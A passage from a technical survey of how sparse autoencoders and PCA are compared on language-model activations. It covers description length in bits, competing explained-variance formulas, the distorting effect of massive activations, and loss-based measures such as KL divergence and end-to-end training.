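One weakness of the comparison is that G and k stay fixed as b grows, so a code with larger blocks has more components and more active coefficients than the SAE beside it. The support term is the same for both, so the saving must come from a smaller residual. The SAEs never have more than 64 active directions, while the block codes have up to 384. To show that blocks are better, one would have to compare the shortest SAE description with the shortest block-code description, and include SAEs with more active components.

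The formula also includes PCA as the case where no blocks are active. The residual is then the whole activation, and the residual term is the number of bits needed to encode it with PCA when the bits are divided optimally among the components. A decomposition compresses better than PCA only if its total is below that number. If the activations were normally distributed, no method could beat PCA, so any advantage an SAE has in bits must come from structure that variances and correlations don't capture.

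### How much the answer depends on the code

The number of principal components that can be encoded in the same number of bits as an SAE's code depends on the precision of the coefficients. The table shows this for the earlier example, with 64 active components out of 16,384. PCA gets one extra bit per coefficient for the sign.

| B for the SAE | SAE bits, simple bound | PCA components | SAE bits, tighter index cost | PCA components |
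|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,088 | 272 | 792 | 198 |
| 7 | 1,344 | 168 | 1,048 | 131 |
| 15 | 1,856 | 116 | 1,560 | 97 |
| 31 | 2,880 | 90 | 2,584 | 81 |

At high precision, the coefficients take up most of the bits and the comparison approaches one at equal L0. Lowering the precision favours fixed PCA, because most of the bits then go to naming the components. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest reducing the precision until the error reaches the tolerated limit, which determines B. In their experiment with handwritten digits, about 5 bits were enough. For 8 × 8 patches of natural images, Ramírez and Sapiro found no practical benefit in storing coefficients in steps finer than 16.

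Giving every principal component 8 bits is also wasteful. By the formula above, a component whose variance is 4 times δ needs only one bit, and 8 bits suit one whose variance is 65,536 times δ. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026), a study of communication systems, divides a fixed number of bits among components to minimise the error, and the least important ones may get none. If PCA divided its bits this way, it could probably use more components than the table shows, or reach a lower error. An SAE could also save bits, for instance by using shorter labels for its most common components.

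Some papers use compression terms without counting bits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures the size of a description by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Doubling the length of every dictionary vector and halving the coefficients would halve this sum without changing the reconstruction, so the measure requires vectors of fixed length. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses L0, which doesn't account for dictionary width. A claim that one method compresses better than another is hard to check without the formula used to measure compression.

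The tolerated error sometimes has little effect on the number of bits needed. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* looked for the fewest bits TopK SAEs needed to support a set of tasks at a given error. In 15 of 18 test problems, tightening the error target from the loosest to the strictest raised the median by at most two bits. The SAEs still used more bits than necessary, since assigning each observation to the nearest known prototype met the targets with only enough bits to identify the prototype. Nobody has a list of prototypes for real activations, and the 1,473 bits calculated for GPT-2 above suggest that the tolerated error can greatly affect the number of bits.

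### Whether short descriptions are understandable

A description can be very short and still explain nothing. The text fully determines GPT-2's activations, so a receiver who has a copy of the network can reconstruct them from the text alone, which takes about 16 bits per token. This is far shorter than any SAE's description, but the decoder is now GPT-2 itself, which is no easier to understand than before.

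Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such codes by requiring independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several components together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, "big", "blue" and "ball" combine into "big blue ball". Without this property, a reader of a dictionary with thousands of components would have to consider millions of pairs and also larger groups. Decoders that add up fixed directions meet the condition, and so do blocks if we treat each block as a unit.

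The condition is too weak to distinguish between the methods considered here, because PCA, k-means and random directions all reconstruct by addition. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat even the raw neurons as independently additive when they calculate the 5,376 bits, although elsewhere they say that neurons are too entangled to interpret one at a time. Counting bits doesn't show whether the meanings of the vectors add up as the vectors themselves do.

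Their evidence that short descriptions are understandable comes from the MNIST digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values but nearly the same squared error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its components looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from looking at the components learned on one small dataset.

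Mencattini and colleagues argue that accuracy and brevity can work against understanding. Using artificial data with known concepts, they measure how mixed a component is as one minus its squared cosine similarity to the closest concept, and average this over the dictionary. In data with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, SAEs pushed towards one concept per component had a higher error at the same L0, or needed a higher L0 for the same error.

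Suppose there are three concepts at right angles, i, j and k, and an SAE has only two components and may use both at once. It could represent j and k and ignore i, or it could replace the component for j with one for i and j together. Mencattini and colleagues show that the mixed component gives a lower error exactly when j occurs more often with i than without it. In that case, training for accuracy produces a component with two meanings, even if the optimisation works perfectly.

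They assume in their calculations that each component is an exact sum of whole concepts, though they don't expect this of real SAEs, and they count active components instead of bits. But their most general result depends on neither choice. Requiring each component to represent one concept leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, so the shortest description that meets this requirement can't be shorter than the shortest one overall, whether length is measured in bits or in L0.

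## Variance explained and squared error

Explained variance is the most common score for these comparisons. It is easy to compute and changes little from one measurement to the next. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four SAE designs on the SAEBench measures and, for each measure, divided the spread between designs by the random variation within a training run. The ratio was highest for explained variance and squared error, at 14.2 for both, compared with 4.2 for classifying text with a single component.

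Several formulas are called "explained variance", and they can rank methods differently. Their values can also depend almost entirely on the few directions in which the activations vary most.

### Several formulas with one name

The mean squared error (MSE) over N tokens is

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

Doubling every activation and its reconstruction quadruples the MSE, so it means little when we compare layers or networks. Some code also divides by d, which makes the MSE for GPT-2 768 times smaller. The FVU avoids both problems by dividing the error by the variance of the activations around their average x̄:

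FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, defines explained variance as 1 − FVU, where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. A decomposition that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

If the formula doesn't subtract x̄, the denominator also includes the squared length of the average. If that squared length is nine times the variance, a decomposition that uses no components and always outputs the average scores 0.90.

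Other papers divide the variance of the error by the variance of the activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) does this for SAEs trained on medical text, and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses this version. This measure ignores any error that is the same on every token, so a reconstruction that is always wrong by the same vector gets a perfect score. It could therefore overstate the quality of a method that has no offset or a badly fitted one.

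The result also depends on when the averaging happens. One can divide the total error by the total variance, as above, or compute a ratio for each token or each coordinate and then average the ratios. The table shows all three results for the four activations from the earlier PCA example, with one active component.

| How explained variance is computed | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Total error divided by total variance | 0.80 | 0.90 |
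| Ratio for each token, then averaged | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Ratio for each coordinate, then averaged | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Averaging the score over tokens gives more weight to activations close to the average activation, where even a small error is a large fraction of the squared distance from the average. This can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose that half the tokens lie at a squared distance of 100 from the average and half at 1. Method A has squared errors of 5 and 1 on the two groups, and method B has 20 and 0.1. When the score is computed from totals, A explains 94% of the variance and B 80%. When it is averaged over tokens, A scores 48% and B 85%. Averaging over coordinates has another weakness, because rotating the axes changes the score.

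Within one paper, any formula may give a sensible ranking if it is applied consistently. Comparisons can be misleading when someone computes a PCA or k-means baseline with one formula and takes the SAE scores from a published table where they were computed with another.

### Why a few directions dominate the score

Let wᵢ be the share of the variance along principal component i, and let FVUᵢ be the unexplained fraction of the variance along that component alone. Because principal components are at right angles, the squared errors along them add up, and so

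FVU = w₁FVU₁ + w₂FVU₂ + … + w_d FVU_d

An error along a component with 50% of the variance counts 500 times as much as the same relative error along one with 0.1%. Fixed PCA sets FVUᵢ to 0 for the k components with the largest weights and leaves it at 1 for the rest, so it removes the error along the directions that affect the score most.

This is a problem in many language models because the variance is spread unevenly. At a few positions in the text, often the first token, activations have enormous values in a few dimensions. These values are called massive activations. Early layers produce them, and later layers use the tokens that have them as attention sinks, which attract attention largely regardless of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along the first principal component.

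With a single dominant direction, the sum above reduces to two terms:

FVU_total = w₁FVU₁ + (1 − w₁)FVU_rest

FVU_rest is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside the first principal component. The SAEs reconstruct that component so accurately that it contributes less than 0.3% of their total error. Dropping the first term gives

FVU_rest / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan checked this on 200,000 tokens of test text, with the same SAE settings as in their PCA comparison. The approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio for all nine models, four of which are in the table.

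| Model | w₁ | Total FVU | FVU outside the first component | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96% of the variance, which gives it the lowest total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of any SAE in the test. However, it leaves 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, more than any other SAE tested.

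### PCA and the SAE on Qwen

The Qwen row of Delisle and Tan's PCA results shows how this affects comparisons between methods. Their scores leave out the first component, so the last column of the table converts them to ordinary explained variance, using the w₁ of 99.888% above.

| Method | Coefficients | FVU outside the first component | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component only | 1 | 1 | 99.89% |
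| Fixed PCA | 65 | 0.595 | 99.93% |
| Adaptive PCA | 65 | 0.472 | 99.95% |
| TopK SAE | 64 | 0.316 | 99.96% |

Every method in the table, including a single direction, explains 100% of the variance when rounded to the nearest whole percent. Fixed PCA and the SAE differ by only 0.03 percentage points, but fixed PCA leaves almost twice as much variance unexplained as the SAE.

The conversion is approximate because the PCA comparison used training activations, while w₁ comes from the test text. On the test text, the SAEs' average FVU outside the first component was 0.330 instead of 0.316, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

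Comparing FVUs as ratios, instead of subtracting percentages of explained variance, partly solves this problem. If both methods reconstruct the first component exactly, the ratio of their total FVUs equals the ratio of their FVUs outside that component, here about 1.9. This fails when one method makes even a small relative error along the first component.

### Which tokens to include

Leaving out the first token of each sequence removes the dominant direction in some models but not in others. In one test, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B, the share fell only from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen it stayed at 99.7%.

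Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, because some published SAEs weren't trained on them. For Gemma-2-2B, this probably removes most of the problem. Delisle and Tan found that the first component's share fell from 77% to 15% when they excluded first positions and special tokens. But GPT-2 has no automatic start token, so its massive activation is usually on an ordinary first word, which excluding special tokens doesn't remove.

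Text length also matters, because longer texts contain proportionally fewer first tokens. A published SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on texts of 128 tokens but 88.1% on texts of 2,049. Outside the first component, it did slightly better on the longer texts, with an FVU of 0.178 instead of 0.194.

Excluding tokens from the test can change which SAE scores better. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the activations whose norm was more than ten times the median, then tested it with and without those activations. Without them, its FVU was 0.093, slightly better than a standard SAE's 0.094. On all tokens, its FVU was 3.5, about 800 times the standard SAE's, because it had never trained on the extreme activations. Readers therefore need to know which tokens the test included.

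Rescaling each token's activation separately has a similar effect. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length, so extreme tokens no longer count for more than the others. For one of these SAEs, the FVU outside the first component was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original scale, but only 1.03 times on the rescaled activations. Multiplying all activations by the same number, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby do before training, leaves the FVU unchanged.

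### Removing the dominant direction before training

Delisle and Tan propose a fix called bypass, which is the separate coefficient for the first principal component mentioned earlier. If v₁ is that component, they subtract (v₁ᵀx)v₁ from each centred activation x, train the SAE on what remains, and add the removed part and the average back to the reconstruction.

On Qwen, bypass lowered the FVU outside the first component from 0.330 to 0.218, a reduction of 34%. In the other eight models, the reduction was between 0.8% and 4.9%. The extra coefficient explains almost none of the improvement on Qwen, because the SAE kept 99.4% of the gain with 63 active components plus the separate coefficient.

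The improvement seems to come from freeing components for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B used about 63 of their 64 active components on directions partly aligned with v₁. These tokens were 1.9% of the Qwen data but accounted for two thirds of the reduction in error.

An SAE can represent one direction with many components whose parts in other directions cancel. For example, let u be at right angles to v₁, and take the components cos θ v₁ + sin θ u and cos θ v₁ − sin θ u. Their sum is 2 cos θ v₁, a multiple of v₁ for any θ and u. TopK does not penalize large coefficients, so it does not favor a single aligned component, and each training run can find a different set.

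Bypass largely removed this arbitrariness. Delisle and Tan ranked Qwen's SAE components by how much the network's loss rose when they removed each one. Bypass raised the share of the top 50 with a close match in another training run from 6% to 99.5%.

The bypass also makes the comparison with PCA more even, since it gives both methods 64 coefficients plus a separate one for the first component. With the bypass, the SAE's FVU outside that component is 0.212 in this comparison. Fixed PCA leaves 2.8 times as much variance unexplained, compared with 1.9 times without the bypass.

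A score that ignores the first component shouldn't replace the usual one, because the network depends on that component. Fixing its coefficient at the average raised Qwen's loss from 2.6 to 8.4. Reporting both scores, together with w₁, lets readers see where each method's errors are.

### Matching on explained variance

One can fix the explained variance and compare how many active components each method needs, rather than fixing L0 and comparing errors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fix the network's loss instead, and report that Gated SAEs need half as many active components as ordinary ones.

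If one method has a lower error at every L0, it also needs fewer components to reach any given error, so both protocols rank the methods in the same order. But the size of the advantage can look very different. On GPT-2, doubling the width of Delisle and Tan's SAEs with 64 active components lowered the median FVU outside the first component from 0.149 to 0.131, while doubling L0 instead lowered it to 0.113. By interpolation, an SAE of the original width would need about 91 active components to match the wider one. The wider SAE therefore has 12% less error at the same L0, or needs 30% fewer active components for the same error. The second figure is larger because the error falls slowly as L0 rises.

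Comparing methods at a fixed L0 and at a fixed FVU can give different rankings when their frontiers cross. Suppose method A has an FVU of 0.20 with 32 active components and 0.12 with 128, while method B has 0.24 and 0.10. A is better at an L0 of 32, but B is better at an FVU of 0.12 because it needs fewer than 128 components. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons, at a single point, can therefore favor either method, depending on which comparison and point it uses.

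Matching on explained variance also requires a precise target, and massive activations make this difficult. The GPT-2 SAEs with 32, 64 and 128 active components explained 99.2%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the total variance. If we counted scores within half a percentage point as equal, we would treat the SAE with 32 active components as matched to the one with 128. On Qwen, PCA reaches 99.88% with one component, so no method could reach that target with fewer. Setting the target for the variance outside the first component avoids this.

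Some methods cannot reach a given target without changing something else. K-means, for example, can lower its error only by adding centroids.

### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes coefficients too small even when the SAE has found the right directions. Suppose that an activation is a times a single component of length 1, with a positive. The SAE chooses the coefficient c that minimises

(a − c)² + λc

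Setting the derivative to zero gives c = a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. In an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a and λ are both 1, and the SAE reconstructs 1/2 instead of 1. If the active components are at right angles, each one adds λ²/4 to the squared error.

To measure this shrinkage, they use the relative reconstruction bias γ. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that any single rescaling can achieve. Minimising E‖x̂/γ − x‖² gives

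γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over tokens. A value of 1 means no bias, and a value below 1 means that the reconstructions are too small. In the example above, γ is (1/4)/(1/2), or 0.5.

Reconstructions can be shorter than the activations without being biased. With centred activations, PCA has a γ of 1, because the error x − x̂ is at right angles to x̂, so x̂ · x equals ‖x̂‖². In the example with four activations, the squared lengths of fixed PCA's reconstructions add up to 80, compared with 100 for the activations, but lengthening the reconstructions would increase the error.

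On a one-layer language model, γ was about 1 for Gated SAEs and below 1 for ordinary ReLU SAEs. The ReLU SAEs' γ fell further as the penalty rose and L0 dropped. A comparison between PCA and a ReLU SAE at low L0 therefore includes error that doesn't come from the SAE's dictionary.

A single rescaling of the reconstructions would lower the squared error by E‖x̂‖²(1/γ − 1)². If γ is 0.9 and the reconstructions have 70% of the mean squared length of the centred activations, the FVU falls from 0.144 to 0.136. Shrinkage can also vary between components, but even a separate scale and offset for each one closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs, as described in the section on parameters.

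An L1 penalty can also help. It favours representing v₁ with one aligned component, because using partly aligned components requires larger coefficients. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to their GPT-2 TopK SAEs, the share of the 50 most important components with a close match in another run rose from 6% to 95%. L0 and the FVU outside the first component changed by less than 1%.

### Whitening

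Whitening, the first step of FastICA, rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance. It was standard preparation for classical sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested it on ReLU and TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They undid the whitening before measuring reconstruction. The probing accuracy in the table measures how well the single best component separates two classes, averaged over 35 tasks.

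| SAE | Explained variance, standard | Explained variance, whitened | Probing accuracy, standard | Probing accuracy, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| TopK | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.809 |

Whitening made reconstruction worse and probing better, so choosing SAEs by explained variance would have selected the ones whose components were less useful for probing. The TopK result is the stronger evidence, because k fixes L0. The ReLU SAEs used the same penalties with and without whitening, but whitening changes the scale of the coefficients being penalized, so L0 may have changed too. Scores on two further tests, which remove components and check whether only the intended concept is affected, improved clearly for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs.

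Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction suffers because whitening gives equal importance to all directions, including noisy ones. That may only partly explain it, since they also compute the training error after undoing the whitening, which restores each direction's original weight. A single error score cannot show which information a reconstruction keeps. Deshpande (2026) notes in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with equal error and equal L0 can preserve different signals that a linear classifier could read.

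Delisle and Tan also tested whitening, with TopK SAEs and a slightly different formula, and measured the error outside the first component separately.

| Model | Total FVU, standard | Total FVU, whitened | FVU outside the first component, standard | FVU outside the first component, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00040 | 0.00096 | 0.323 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 0.0049 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
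| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.0095 | 0.221 | 0.218 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0440 | 0.0491 | 0.198 | 0.200 |

Whitening made all four SAEs worse by total FVU. Outside the first component, it improved three of them and removed 39% of the error on Qwen. About three quarters of the whitened Qwen SAE's total error lies along the first component, where the relative error is still below 0.1%. Neither score reliably predicted the effect on the network's loss, which improved with whitening on Qwen but got worse on GPT-2.

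## The network's own loss after substitution

Squared error weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, but the network may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. A more direct test is to put the reconstruction into the network and measure how its predictions change:

1. Run the network on a text and record the probabilities it assigns to each next token.
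2. Run it again, but replace every activation x at the chosen layer with its reconstruction x̂.
3. Let the remaining layers compute their output from x̂, with their weights unchanged.
4. Compare the two sets of predictions.

The usual measure is the rise in cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to minimize. Cross-entropy, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted reconstructions at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which corresponds to a rise of 0.47 nats in cross-entropy.

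The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the new predictions with the original ones instead of with the text. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) is its probability after substitution, then

KL = Σ P(t) ln (P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t in the vocabulary

If the text were sampled from the network's own predictions, the expected rise in cross-entropy would equal the KL divergence. In practice they can differ. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.4, "dog" 0.5 and "car" 0.1, and substitution swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "car". If the next word is "cat", the cross-entropy is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.64 nats.

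Cross-entropy can improve while KL divergence gets worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions led to better predictions than the original activations did. With 64 active components, its KL divergence was 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE, and its squared error was nearly twice as high. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help prediction, which moves the output towards the correct token and away from the original prediction. KL divergence is the better measure for describing the network as it is, including its mistakes.

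### Loss recovered and its reference point

Loss recovered, the score from the comparison of Switch SAEs, is calculated from the cross-entropy (CE):

loss recovered = (CE_reference − CE_substituted) / (CE_reference − CE_original)

The reference is usually zero ablation, which replaces the activations with zeros. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss after substitution is 3.3 and the loss after zero ablation is 12. Loss recovered is then 8.7/9, or 96.7%. If the reference is instead the average activation, and this gives a loss of 8, the same reconstruction scores 4.7/5, or 94%. Changing only the reference nearly doubles the unrecovered share, from 3.3% to 6%.

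*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a reconstruction gets a negative score if it raises the loss more than the reference does. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) computes a similar score from the KL divergence by dividing the divergence after substitution by the divergence after zero ablation and subtracting the result from 1.

The reference also makes scores from different parts of a network hard to compare. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, while zeroing the output of one MLP removes a single layer's contribution. Suppose the first raises the loss from 3.0 to 12 and the second only to 3.5. A substitution that raises the loss by 0.03 then recovers 99.7% at the first site and 94% at the second. This may partly explain why TopK and Switch SAEs scored lower on MLP outputs than on the residual stream in the earlier comparison.

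### Converting loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues criticise the zero-ablation reference because it makes even poor reconstructions look good. Their largest SAE, with 16 million components, recovered 98.2% of the loss when they substituted its reconstructions into GPT-4. But the resulting loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

To make this conversion, one needs the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. One fits a curve to them, finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the substituted loss, and divides by the compute used for the original model. As an illustration, suppose that the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. The equivalent share of compute is then

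(CE_original / CE_substituted)²⁰

because 1/0.05 is 20. With an original loss of 3.0 and a zero-ablation loss of 12, this gives:

| Loss after substitution | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.30 | 96.7% | 15% |
| 3.15 | 98.3% | 38% |
| 3.03 | 99.7% | 82% |

The three values of loss recovered lie within 3 percentage points of one another, but the equivalent compute ranges from 15% to 82%.

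The Pythia models allow a comparison without an assumed curve, because they were all trained on the same amount of text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a loss of 2.97 for the unmodified Pythia-6.9B and 3.15 for Pythia-1.4B. A substitution that raised the larger model's loss to 3.15 would make it no better at prediction than a model with about a fifth of its parameters and training compute. If zero ablation gave a loss of 12, loss recovered would still be 98%.

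Converting to equivalent compute is often impractical because it requires a family of comparable models, and the result depends on the fitted curve. The conversion isn't needed to decide which of two methods is better when both are tested on the same layer, network and text, because the rise in cross-entropy, loss recovered and equivalent compute all rank them in the same order. Only the apparent size of the difference changes. Yin and colleagues report both the rise and loss recovered, so readers can work out the reference used to calculate loss recovered.

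### Why squared error and loss can disagree

Consider activations with two coordinates. The first is 3 or −3 and the second is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, so the first coordinate has 90% of the variance. The later layers ignore it and use only the second coordinate to predict whether the next word is "yes" or "no". They give "yes" a probability of 0.9 if the second coordinate is 1, 0.1 if it is −1 and 0.5 if it is 0, and the first two of these probabilities are correct. With one component, a decomposition can keep either coordinate:

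| Coordinate kept | Explained variance | Cross-entropy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (the choice of PCA) | 0.90 | 0.693 | 0% |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.325 | 100% |

PCA gets the best possible squared error but removes everything the network needs.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a similar direction in GPT-2, the first principal component before layer 10. The SAE described in the first section had 593 components around this direction. In the replacement test mentioned there, this direction had a KL divergence of only 0.01, the lowest of the first 30 principal components. An SAE trained partly on the network's output had largely stopped reconstructing it. The correlation between the direction's original and reconstructed coefficients was 0.996 at the first position but 0.262 elsewhere.

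The first position matters because of the massive activations there. Delisle and Tan fixed the coefficient of the first principal component (PC1) either at its overall average or at its average for each position in the text. They also tried removing the second component (PC2) or a random direction. The table gives the change in cross-entropy from each intervention in five models.

| Model | PC1 at overall average | PC1 at position average | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
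|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.799 | +0.004 | +0.290 | +0.009 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.411 | +0.303 | +0.078 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.010 | 0.000 | +0.147 | −0.001 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +5.865 | +1.859 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.330 | +0.002 | −0.094 | 0.000 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, the loss depends on the typical value of PC1 at each position, but hardly on the remaining variation along PC1. The same direction can therefore look essential or irrelevant depending on what replaces it. In Qwen and Pythia-6.9B, position averages don't preserve enough of PC1 to keep the loss low, probably because massive activations also occur at less predictable positions.

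The second principal component (PC2) shows even more clearly that variance is a poor guide to importance. Removing it raised GPT-2's loss by 0.29, left Qwen's almost unchanged and lowered Gemma-2-9B's by 0.09. Keeping PC2 always reduces squared error, but it may make Gemma's predictions worse.

Direct comparisons of SAEs with truncated PCA or NMF on this measure seem to be rare. The PCA baseline of Karvonen and colleagues keeps every component, so it leaves the loss unchanged, as the network's own neurons would. The available evidence mostly concerns single directions. According to Braun and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues found that changing SAE components affected the output more than changing principal components did. Gao and colleagues removed components one at a time from layer 8 of GPT-2 and estimated what share of possible next tokens each removal affected. The share was 10%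 to 14% for SAE components and 60% for neurons in the residual stream, close to the 64% expected for random effects. These shares measure how concentrated each effect is, not how well a whole decomposition preserves the loss.

Among SAEs of one design, squared error can be a good stand-in for the loss. When Gao and colleagues varied only the width and kept L0 fixed, both the KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy followed a power law in squared error. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs preserved the loss better than SAEs with other activation functions. The relationship also failed to hold when they let a trained TopK SAE use more components than it had used in training, which made squared error much worse but affected the loss less.

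### Errors of the same size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors change GPT-2's predictions more than random errors of the same size. For each activation x, he measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction x̂, then replaced x with a random point at that distance. Both substitutions have the same squared error, but the SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions much more. This suggested that SAEs make systematic errors in directions that affect the network's output.

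Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result on about 2 million tokens but questioned the baseline. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the vectors in each pair as the direction of the error. They also tried the difference between two real activations.

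Errors of either kind changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match varied between layers. At layer 6 the KL divergences were nearly the same. So the SAE's errors are about as harmful as other errors that follow the covariance of the activations, and more harmful than errors spread evenly over all directions. SAE errors are still far from random. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

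This could affect comparisons with PCA. An error spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions has only about 8% of its squared length along the first 64 principal components, while fixed PCA with 64 components has no error along them. PCA's errors might therefore do less damage than SAE errors of the same size. But they could also do more, as the example with two coordinates shows, and the only way to find out for a given layer is to test by substitution.

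### Training on the network's output

One can train an SAE on the network's loss if that is what matters. Braun and colleagues compared three training objectives. In all three, φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty and the network's weights stay fixed.

- **Local.** The ordinary objective is ‖x − x̂‖² + φ‖z‖₁.
- **End-to-end.** The SAE minimises KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁, where y is the network's original output and ŷ is its output after substitution. Nothing in this objective requires x̂ to resemble x.
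- **End-to-end with downstream error.** This adds a penalty for differences in the layers after the SAE.

For an SAE at layer l of a network with L layers, the added penalty is

β / (L − l) × Σ ‖x̂⁽ʲ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖², summed over the layers j from l + 1 to L − 1

where x⁽ʲ⁾ is the original activation at layer j, x̂⁽ʲ⁾ is the activation there after substitution, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The SAEs were trained on GPT-2 and have 46,080 components. The table shows results for layer 6. A component counts as in use if it was active at least once across 500,000 tokens.

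| Training objective | L0 | Components in use | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Local | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needs 27.5 active components, and the local SAE needs 69.4, for almost the same rise in loss. At an L0 of about 40, the end-to-end SAE raises the loss less than half as much as the local one. The results at layers 2 and 10 were similar.

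The order reverses for squared error, where the local SAE is far better, partly because its reconstructions are closer in length to the activations. After the first position, they were on average 92% as long as the activations, compared with 31% for the end-to-end SAE and 56% for the version with downstream error. Shorter reconstructions can still work in GPT-2 because each later layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, but squared error includes the full effect of the missing length. Rescaling the activations before measuring raised the end-to-end SAEs' explained variance considerably, but they still reconstructed worse than the local SAE.

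End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step runs the rest of the network. Extra compute doesn't seem to explain the advantage, though, because giving the local SAEs 76,800 components or twice as much training data made no noticeable difference.

Comparing PCA with an end-to-end SAE therefore changes both the type of decomposition and the objective. To isolate the effect of the decomposition type, one could choose the k directions that minimise the KL divergence instead of the k with the most variance, or compare PCA with a local SAE.

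### Other pathways through the network

A method trained on the output may produce the right predictions through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. To see this, add a third coordinate to the earlier example. Suppose that it is zero in every real activation, and that the later layers respond to the sum of the second and third coordinates. An SAE could leave the first two coordinates at zero and write the value of the second into the third. The network's predictions would not change, so the KL divergence would be zero. But the squared error would be 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 against a variance of 10, giving an explained variance of −0.10, and the SAE's only component would point in a direction that the network never uses.

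Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem. Substituting the end-to-end SAE changed activations in later layers much more than substituting the local SAE did. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different components, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

Their remedy is the downstream error term. With it, errors in the later layers were close to those of the local SAE, and separate training runs found similar components. The SAE still needed only about half as many active components as the local one. However, the term can bring back what end-to-end training was meant to remove. In the example, the first coordinate may persist into later layers even though it doesn't affect the output, and the SAE then has to reconstruct it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may lead the SAE to learn less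 important components.

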